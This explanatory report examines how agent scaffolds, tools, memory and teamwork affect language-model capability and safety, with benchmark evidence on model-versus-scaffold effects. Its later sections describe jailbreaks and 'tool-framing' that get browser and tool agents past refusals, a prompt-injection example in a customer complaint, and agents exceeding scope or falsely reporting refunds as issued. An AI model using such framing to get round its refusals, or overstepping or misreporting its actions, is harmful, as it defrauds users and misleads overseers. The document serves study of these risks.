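# How tools, self-modification and teamwork change the safety of language models

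## What separates an agent from a chat-only model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. A chat-only model, such as a simple chatbot, only produces text for a person to read. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to the model and runs it again. Engineers call this software a scaffold or, more recently, a harness. Agents now write and run code, manage files and handle customer accounts. Most methods for making models safe, and for testing whether they are, were developed for chat-only models. It is an open question how far their results hold once the same model can act.

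### What the model produces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The model produces all its output this way, whether it is a poem or an instruction to a bank.

Training sets the model's probabilities. The model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Developers then train it further on text formatted as conversations, in which it writes only the assistant's part.

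Models learn to refuse mainly in this later phase. In a common method, the model produces two answers to one request, a person or another model marks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. When the request is for help forging a doctor's signature, the better answer is a polite no. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has Claude write example conversations and rank possible responses as training material, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. These methods make one kind of text more likely than another in situations that resemble the training examples, but they don't reliably remove the knowledge that a harmful answer would need. The examples are mostly short. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes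 the leading methods as usually comparing two text replies to a single brief input.

### The agent loop

Suppose a shop charged a customer £540 for a £450 order, and the owner asks a model to correct the payment. A chat-only model can work out that the customer is owed £90, explain how to issue a refund and draft an apology. The owner still has to issue the refund in the payment system, which gives them a chance to notice if the model got the sum wrong.

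An agent handles the same request in several steps. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the owner's message and descriptions of four tools, one each for looking up orders, looking up payments, issuing refunds and sending email. The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. The scaffold recognises the format, checks that the shop permits the call, runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. It then runs the model again on all of this text. The model's second output calls the payment lookup. Its third, produced with both figures in the prompt, calls the refund tool for £90. The scaffold may hold this call until the owner approves it. After the payment system returns a confirmation, the model writes a closing message to the owner and signals that it has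 finished.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out the same cycle and adds a detail that matters for security. Every message is labeled with its source, such as the user or a tool, and the application always sets that label, not the model. The owner's request and the text returned by the order database therefore reach the model with different labels, although both are tokens in one sequence.

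*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential design for such loops, states the idea formally. At step *t* the model has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and assigns each possible next action a probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). *ReAct* also counts a written thought as an action, one that changes the context but nothing outside it. An order number misread at step one therefore remains in the input at every later step, unless the scaffold removes it or a later result prompts a correction.

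Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the scaffold by four functions: it mediates between model output and external action, carries state from one run of the model to the next, constrains which actions go through, and keeps memory, observations and recovery outside the model. Liu distinguishes the scaffold from the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on. In the shop, the order database and the payment system are part of the environment, while the rule that holds large refunds for approval is part of the scaffold.

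A program can also use a model without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and "workflow" for systems in which a programmer's code sets the steps. For example, the shop could write code that always looks up the order, has the model compute the difference, and then issues the refund. The model would still affect the refund amount, but not which step comes next.

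### Four additions

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}). Each node *i* has a model ψᵢ, a context Cᵢ that holds its prompt and memory, and a set of tools Wᵢ. The architecture Γ determines how control passes between nodes. In these terms, a chat-only model is the simplest case, with one node, no tools, and a context that holds only the current conversation.

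*Tools* let the model's output have effects without a person carrying them out. OpenAI says an agent should minimize side effects such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening permissions, and should take particular care when an effect is hard to reverse. Tools that only read also pose risks, because they bring text written by strangers into the prompt, and a request for a web page can send out private data in the page's address.

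*Persistent memory* is text that the scaffold stores outside the model and puts back into later prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a bare model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing from one session to the next. Some chat products now add memory too, so memory does not cleanly separate them from agents. Liu describes files of working procedures that coding agents load when they start a job. Anyone who edits such a file changes the agent's behaviour without retraining the model. Memory also allows a conversation to affect what the agent does long afterwards. If the agent stores a note that a customer's refunds need no approval, the note can shape a payment months later.

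*Self-modification* is a change that an agent makes to its own scaffold, tools, memory or model weights (the numbers that training sets) and that persists into later runs. Gao and colleagues write it as an update, Πⱼ₊₁ = *f*(Πⱼ, τⱼ, *r*ⱼ), in which the system for the next task depends on the present system Πⱼ, the record τⱼ of what it did and the feedback *r*ⱼ it received. They require that the change come from the agent's own experience and alter its later behaviour, which excludes following an instruction for a single task. An agent that saves a new refund script, which is faster because it skips the order lookup, has modified itself. Saving the customer's new address is ordinary memory, and the note about approvals is a borderline case. With self-modification, the system that handles refunds next month may differ from the one the owner tested, even though no person changed it.

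Adding *other agents* creates a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages or act in a shared environment. The shop might have one agent examine complaints, another issue refunds and a third write to customers. The refund agent then acts on another agent's summary and may never see the order itself, so mistakes and false claims pass from one agent to the next. Responsibility is also harder to trace. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that once agents hand work to subagents, a user can no longer follow the job as a single thread of actions.

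### From lookups to teams

The earliest of these systems had limited tools, which could lead to new kinds of errors but could not alter anything. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, searched the web to answer questions. For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave their model an interface to Wikipedia that let it search for a page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer.

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists went further with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, open-source programs that had the model turn a user's goal into a list of tasks and work through it, with each output feeding into the next prompt. The programs attracted a lot of attention, but they often drifted from the goal or repeated the same steps. Commercial developers were mostly more cautious and built workflows, an approach Liu dates to 2023 and 2024, in which the model handles designated steps in a pipeline laid out by a programmer.

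As models improved, programmers let them control the sequence of steps. According to Liu, engineering effort then shifted from writing the steps to setting the conditions under which a model may choose them: limits on the number of loops, permission checks, sessions that can resume after an interruption, and methods for condensing a history that is too long for the model's input. By 2026, developers were combining such agents into teams that share long jobs. Metavert's *Agent Harness* describes an Anthropic service in which a lead agent delegates to specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools, all working on the same files. It also describes Prime Agent, an open-source system released in August 2026 that lets an agent edit its own harness.

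### What "safe" means for an agent

Safety in this setting is several properties, and a system can have one without another.

Chat training targets refusal of harmful requests more directly than any other property. Researchers measure refusal by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system declines to carry out. An agent's refusal has to show in its actions, so an agent that objects in writing but then issues a fraudulent refund has not refused.

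An agent can exceed the user's authority even when the request itself is proper. The owner asked for one correction of £90. An agent that goes on to search a year of orders and refund every discrepancy has exceeded its authority, even if its calculations are correct. OpenAI addresses this with an agreed scope that specifies which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not go outside that scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It also needs explicit authorisation to create sub-agents or modify itself.

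An agent also has to resist prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a line in a customer's complaint might direct the refund to a different account. OpenAI's default is that text in a tool's results has no authority. But users sometimes delegate authority to such text, as when they want a coding agent to follow a project's instruction file, so the agent cannot disregard every instruction it finds.

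Truthful reporting matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent reports on its own actions. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes what an agent says at the end of a run from the actual outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If a shop's agent falsely reports "refund issued", the customer is left without the refund and the owner has no reason to check.

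Corrigibility is the degree to which a system tolerates or helps people who intervene to change it or shut it down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask models to generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over their other ethical aims. Training is imperfect and may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views, which people need to be able to find and fix before they do damage. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish this priority from blind obedience to users or to Anthropic, since an agent may object to a stop order as long as it doesn't work around it.

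Finally, an agent's behaviour depends on its history if it has memory, can modify itself, or receives messages from other agents. A good test result therefore describes such an agent only as it was when tested, whereas a result for a stateless model remains valid until the developer changes the model.

Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI states outright that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification.

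### Capability, propensity and exposure

When an agent causes harm that the same model in chat would not have caused, the difference may come from its capability, propensity or exposure. *Capability* is what a system can do, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define as what it would usually succeed at if it tried. *Propensity* is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. *Exposure* covers the tools, accounts and data within its reach and the limits on their use.

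*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), with a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Readiness to act without asking is one such propensity. The refund agent sends the owner a question before every lookup if it has too little, and pays the wrong customer if it has too much.

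Exposure depends on permissions, which someone can change without touching the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which concerns structured arguments that a system is safe to use, makes a similar distinction. A safety claim may rest on design choices, such as disabling a tool or a network connection, or on the assumption that the system is unable or unwilling to do harm. The second kind of claim mixes capability with propensity, although a better model can gain the ability to do harm, while a cleverly worded request can get a model to do harm it would otherwise refuse to do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capability" more broadly, for the actions a system can carry out with its tools and resources, which includes much of what exposure means here.

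The refund example shows how each can change without the others. Suppose the agent often miscalculates when an order mixes currencies. The shop switches to a model that gets these sums right but asks for approval just as often and has the same £100 limit. Only capability has changed. Now suppose the shop keeps its original model and adds a line to the prompt telling it not to bother the owner with small matters. The agent stops asking before it pays. Its arithmetic and permissions are the same, so only its propensity has changed. Finally, suppose the owner raises the refund limit from £100 to £10,000 and changes nothing else. The agent makes the same mistakes at the same rate, but the worst of them can now cost a hundred times as much.

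In practice, a change usually affects more than one of exposure, capability and propensities. Connecting a chat-only model to the payment system increases its exposure, but it also raises its capability by letting it check figures it would otherwise have guessed. The instructions that explain the new tools may shift its propensities as well. A chatbot and an agent built on the same model can therefore differ in all three ways, even though their weights are identical.

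## How much of an agent's ability comes from its tools and how much from the model?

An agent can usually do more than a chat-only model with the same weights, and the source of that difference matters for safety. A developer who tests a model in a poor scaffold may conclude that it cannot carry out a cyberattack, even though someone with a better scaffold could get it to do so. Developers may also wrongly expect that removing a tool will remove a danger, if they credit the tool with an ability the model already has. Researchers have mostly studied the question on ordinary tasks, such as fixing software and looking up facts, where success is easy to score.

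### What tools supply

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, groups tools into search, code sandboxes (isolated computers that run the model's code) and interfaces to other programs. Search provides information that did not exist when training ended, such as today's exchange rate, which even a very capable model cannot know without looking it up. Code lets the model calculate a long multiplication exactly instead of predicting the digits and possibly getting one wrong. An agent that runs a faulty program also receives the error message and can correct the line that caused it, whereas a chat-only model gets no sign of the fault.

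Files let an agent store information beyond its context window, which is the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Running in a loop also lets the agent try again after a failure.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) measured how much one kind of storage contributes to an agent's success. They built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time, including one that has the model summarise its older history when the context fills up. With this part on, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed 44% of a set of hospital administration tasks in a web browser. With it off, the model could still take each step but could no longer finish long tasks, because its history outgrew the input limit. This happened in 67 of 72 runs, and success fell by 39 percentage points.

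Tools also have drawbacks. Their descriptions lengthen the prompt, and the model has to write its requests in a strict format. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separately measured the losses from the changed prompt and the calling format, and the gain from running the tool. When they added distracting material to the questions, the gain was often smaller than the losses, and a model reasoning without tools could do as well. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) recommends calling a tool only if the model cannot solve the problem adequately alone and the expected improvement justifies the expense.

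### Equal budgets

Agents usually use more tokens, time and money than chat-only models, so a higher score may come from the extra resources rather than the tools. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a programming problem on any one try. If a test program can recognise a correct answer, five independent tries solve the problem with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An agent that revises its program over five rounds and succeeds 80% of the time does far better than a single try but slightly worse than five independent ones.

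Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, made this comparison on 216 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Independent sampling was more accurate than the agents for the same cost and for the same number of model calls, across models and levels of difficulty. The result applies to self-contained problems, whose statements include everything needed for a solution. Fresh attempts would not give the shop's refund agent information it lacks, such as what a customer had paid.

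Budgets also affect comparisons between agents. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on three-dimensional scenes, scored the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the lowest limit to the highest, and the ranking changed as the limit increased. Which agent scores best may therefore depend on the step limit a benchmark uses.

The evidence suggests that researchers cannot let agents use as much computation as they like and correct for the difference afterwards, because computation and success do not have a fixed relationship. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) held the model and agent software fixed over 312 runs and found a rank correlation of +0.55 between the share of the computing budget used and the score. Using more computation may have raised scores, but agents whose searches were going well may also have kept going.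 The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models and scaffolds on shared benchmarks, found that token use and accuracy rose together on six of nine benchmarks. But raising the models' reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 combinations.

Experimenters therefore have to choose which budget to match and fix it in advance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) matches tool permissions, resource budgets and the conditions for ending a run, while each scaffold keeps its own prompts, memory handling and recovery steps. Wang and colleagues gave every run one hour and every scaffold the same context window, but they let token use vary. On one set of clinical data tasks, Qwen used 1.7 million tokens per run in one scaffold and 4.0 million in another. The scaffold that used more tokens scored lower, so extra tokens cannot explain that gap. When the scaffold that uses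 more tokens scores higher, a reader needs scores at several budgets to tell whether the scaffold itself is better or the extra tokens raised its score.

### Splitting the score

With budgets matched, an experimenter can run every model in every scaffold, several times each, and split the scores into parts. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on run *s* as

*y*ₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

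Here μ is the overall average score. The model effect αₘ is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus μ, and the scaffold effect βₕ is a scaffold's average score across all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting μ and both effects, so it is positive when a model and scaffold do better together than their separate averages predict. The noise εₘₕₛ is the score of one run minus the average for its pair.

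An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how this works. Each score is an average over many runs, so noise is negligible.

| | Plain loop | Rich scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Model B | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Average | 35 | 52.5 | 43.75 |

The overall average is 43.75. Model A averages 18.75 points below that and model B 18.75 above. The plain loop averages 8.75 points below the overall average and the rich scaffold 8.75 above. If the effects simply added up, model B in the rich scaffold would score 43.75 + 18.75 + 8.75 = 71.25. It scores 75, so the interaction for that pair is 3.75 points.

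Suppose a company replaces model A in the plain loop with model B in the rich scaffold, and its score rises from 20 to 75. How much of the 55-point rise is attributed to the model depends on which change is made first. If the company changes the model first, the score goes from 20 to 50 to 75, which gives the model 30 points and the scaffold 25. If it changes the scaffold first, the score goes from 20 to 30 to 75, which gives the scaffold 10 points and the model 45. Both accounts are correct, and they differ by 15 points because the rich scaffold adds 10 points to model A's score and 25 to model B's.

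A fair compromise, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is to average over the two orders. This gives 37.5 points to the model and 17.5 to the scaffold. The formula gives the same split, since its two model effects are 37.5 points apart and its two scaffold effects are 17.5 apart. But the average divides the 15 points of interaction equally only by convention, because the data don't determine how much of the interaction belongs to the model or the scaffold.

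Researchers often report shares of variance instead of points. They square each effect, add up the squares over all the scores and divide by the total. In the example, the model accounts for 80% of the variance, the scaffold for 17% and the interaction for only 3%, even though the scaffold helps one model two and a half times as much as the other.

The variance shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the experimenter chose, and can be very different for another set. If model C, which scores 48 in the plain loop and 70 in the rich scaffold, replaces model A while model B and both scaffolds stay the same, the scaffold's share jumps from 17% to 97%, because the two models are now almost equally good.

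The unit of measurement matters too, because a model that already scores 95 cannot gain 25 points. Many studies therefore use odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) or their logarithm. The rich scaffold multiplies model A's odds by 1.7 and model B's by 3, so the interaction remains here when measured in odds, though in other cases it would disappear.

### What the crossed experiments found

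Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and noise for 18%. But when agents had to find facts in patient histories too long for one context window, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. When agents had to complete workflows over many clinical records, noise accounted for 40% because they so rarely succeeded.

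Much of the scaffold's effect in this experiment was on whether the model delivered an answer at all. On calculation and retrieval tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One scaffold hit the time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen. A scaffold can therefore raise a score a lot without improving the model's medical reasoning.

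Public leaderboards offer more data but a worse design, since teams enter whatever combinations of model and scaffold they like. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. At first the scaffold seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the two effects. Among the 35 entries where models were tried in several scaffolds and scaffolds with several models, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The scaffold's share could plausibly lie anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where models and scaffolds were mixed more thoroughly, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

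*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller role for the scaffold. Over more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the study tested only two scaffolds, and both were simple loops. One was ReAct, a 2022 design, and the other was a version with structured tool calls. The three models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). Comparing similar scaffolds and dissimilar models will produce a small scaffold share, just as comparing models B and C produced a large one.

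Their second experiment is better evidence that the model can limit an agent's ability. They placed the opening steps of an earlier successful run in the model's context, which gives more help than any ordinary scaffold. In routine computational work, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. On problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, the models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

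Scaffolds had much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another used the same model in three roles, to plan, act and rate progress. The third had the model write a full plan before it got access to tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those attempts as wrong shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14.

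Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, which is plausible because a strong model might plan and check its work without prompting. The prediction held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold the most. GPT-5.5, a comparably advanced model from OpenAI, had a gap of only 6 points. Stronger models therefore don't always depend less on their scaffold, and the effect seems to vary with the developer as well as with ability.

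On the harder questions, the plain loop averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the three-role scaffold and 6.4 for the one that planned first, and it produced the most output tokens. So extra effort does not explain the other two scaffolds' gains, but a difference in tools might. The plain loop had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two shared a search tool and an editor. Those two raised Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of planning and tools on the 28-point gain.

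### Rankings that depend on the scaffold

Someone choosing between models may not mind if a scaffold raises every score by ten points. A scaffold that changes which model comes first is a bigger problem, and this depends on the interaction. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well two scaffolds drawn at random would agree on the ranking of the same models. With very many tasks, their measure comes down to

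agreement = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(interaction))

where *V* is variance. The scaffold's own effect is absent, because raising all the models equally leaves their order unchanged. A value of 1 means that all scaffolds give the same ranking.

Across nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The plausible range for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, and even the top of that range would be too low to trust a ranking from a single scaffold.

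Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks help so little because each one repeats the same mismatch between models and scaffolds. Testing in more scaffolds addresses this source of uncertainty.

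In extreme cases the scaffold does the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring also gave invented records full credit if they had the right format. Neither problem was enough to fix on its own, but when the researchers both handed the decisions to the models and checked the records against the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 to 0.000.

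### Equal scores, different solutions

A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to run the code behind a published paper and report a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks both in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark, and in OpenCode, a general coding scaffold. But on 12 of the tasks, it succeeded in one scaffold and failed in the other.

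The run records show that the scaffold changed how the model worked. When a task concerned a figure, the agent could compute the value with code or have the model look at an image of the figure. Opus 4.5 looked at an image in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. GPT-5.4 did so in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. Looking at the figure usually worked after the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

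These habits suited some models far better than others, as the accuracy of two newer models shows:

| | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus does much better than GPT-5.4 in the first column. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead in the other two, though the differences are too small to be conclusive and the reasoning settings varied between runs. Hardy and colleagues could still find the most agreement on this benchmark family because they compared 34 models of widely different ability, and one pair changing order has little effect on a ranking that long.

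*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about agents that write scaffolds, provides similar evidence. The researchers tested GPT-4o with five scaffolds on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds steer the same model towards different problems, and that even the best one missed 37 issues that another scaffold solved.

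Chance could produce some of this pattern. If a single scaffold had an even chance of solving each issue on every run, five runs would solve 97% of the issues at least once and only 3% every time. To measure the scaffolds' contribution, researchers would have to compare five different scaffolds with five runs of the best one, and Hao and colleagues report no such control. The CORE-Bench evidence is stronger on this point, because a jump from 1% to 56% in how often a model looks at figures is too large to be luck.

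### When models and scaffolds improve together

Comparisons over time are harder still. Developers usually test a new model in a new scaffold, so yearly gains on a leaderboard combine progress in both. If nobody runs last year's model in this year's scaffold, or the reverse, no statistical method can recover the missing scores.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems that has no scaffold. Each model reads the problem and writes a program directly, without tools or a loop. *CurveShift* tested whether recent models had improved more on hard tasks than their general improvement would explain. The data covered 66 models and 1,055 problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether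 it did better on the hard ones than that ability predicted.

A general rise in ability explains most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. But models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, solved about 25% of hard problems, compared with the roughly 18% predicted from their other results. Scaffolds cannot explain this difference because the models were tested without them.

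The method gets a clean answer by narrowing the question. It covers short, self-contained programming problems, and Meng and colleagues do not extend the finding to long tasks that an agent does on its own. It also does not measure how well a model uses tools, so a model that had improved only at recovering from failed tool calls would appear not to have improved. In the invented example, the method adds a "no scaffold" column and leaves the other two columns blank.

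### Why the two may not come apart

Developers increasingly build models and scaffolds to fit each other, although the formula treats them as separate parts that an experimenter can swap freely. They train models to call tools, so part of the skill of using a scaffold is now in the model's weights. A model trained on one format for tool calls may do worse with another, and its low score then reflects unfamiliarity with the format as well as lack of ability.

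In one version of Wang and colleagues' scaffold, a model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general command. Qwen found the right tools but called them directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. This version lowered the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on all four kinds of task. The problem came from the combination of model and scaffold, since either a scaffold that accepted direct calls or a model that followed the procedure would have avoided it.

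Companies that sell both a model and a scaffold can tune each to the other. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that commercial models do best in their own developer's software. More recent results are mixed. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but did worse than OpenHands, an independent scaffold, on a third. Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, never gave GPT its highest score. Wang and colleagues looked at 20 combinations of model and task type and found only two in which the best scaffold's lead was larger than the choice of tasks could explain. In both, the best scaffold was Anthropic's Claude Code, running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

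No scaffold is best for every model, and none is neutral. Even a plain loop favours models that plan well without prompting. Testing all models in the same scaffold gives them the same setup, but it favours whichever model the scaffold happens to suit. Letting each team bring its own scaffold removes that advantage, but then the result depends on how much work each team put in. Averaging over many scaffolds is more robust, although the average still depends on which ones the experimenter includes.

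The contributions of the model and the scaffold can be partly separated, though this is difficult. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, with no interaction between them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its estimates for models correlated at 0.974 with their results in one fixed scaffold. Those results were also among the data used to make the estimates, which favoured a high correlation, but Bulut repeated the check without them and still found a correlation of 0.95. He could also predict the score of a new model-scaffold pairing to within 4 to 7 percentage points on average, provided that he had seen both the model and the scaffold in other pairings.

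Averages like these can hide large errors in individual predictions. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% with the same scaffold, but 38% or more with two others. The additive model is good enough to forecast a typical score on coding tasks, but not to certify that a particular model in a particular scaffold cannot do something.

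### When to measure the whole system

Often nobody needs to separate the model's contribution from that of the tools. A company that buys an agent will use a particular model in a particular scaffold, and it should test that combination. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends this to software teams because the scaffold affects both an agent's running cost and its success rate. In the GAIA experiment, the price of a correct answer to a harder question ranged from $0.23 to $1.20 across the combinations, and the cheapest combination was also the most accurate.

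Whole systems are also much easier to rank than models alone. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of whole-system rankings at between 0.935 and 0.994, on the same benchmarks where the reliability of model rankings fell as low as 0.148. A good match between model and scaffold makes it harder to isolate the model's contribution, but it benefits anyone who will use the two together.

The same applies to safety tests of a system about to go into use. The shop's owner needs to know whether the refund agent stays within its limits with its actual prompt, tools and permissions, and its model's average behaviour across other scaffolds is not enough to establish that.

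The model itself is the right thing to evaluate when other people will choose the scaffold. A developer that publishes weights or sells access to a model cannot foresee everything that customers and attackers will build around it. For dangerous capabilities, testers need the model's highest score across scaffolds rather than its average, because an attacker will look for the best scaffold. Testers can try several strong scaffolds and report the highest score, but that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, treats its own published results as lower bounds for this reason.

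Either kind of test is useful only if readers know how it was set up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that every published score come with a description of the scaffold, and that benchmarks either use one scaffold for all models or test every combination of model and scaffold. The description also needs a version number. Bulut found that repeated entries with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error can explain, probably in part because the software had changed between entries.

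## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse as an agent?

The most direct way to find out is to give one model the same harmful request twice, once as a chatbot and once with tools, and compare how often it refuses. Models usually refuse less often with tools, but the drop ranges from about 4 percentage points to about 40. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models. The rest depends on how researchers word the two versions of the request, which standing instructions they put in the system prompt that precedes the user's message, and whether they count a blocked or abandoned attempt as harm.

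### The first browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a web browser, using BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks on real and imitation websites. The models refused harmful instructions as chatbots, but the agents built on them did not. When people rewrote the requests to get past the refusals, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of the 100 tasks, and one running o1-preview, an early reasoning model, pursued 63.

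Those two figures reflect the rewritten requests as well as the move from chat to a browser. A rewritten request of this kind is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model drop its refusals, and Kumar and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed for chatbots also worked on browser agents. The figures also count every task the agents pursued, whether or not they completed it. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

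### The same intent in two forms

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* used 1,040 pairs of prompts covering 13 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair states a harmful request directly, and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. In the shop, the direct version might ask for help stealing from the owner through false refunds. The tool version might give the agent twelve order numbers and ask it to look up each order and refund it to a given card.

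| | Refused when asked directly | Refused as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

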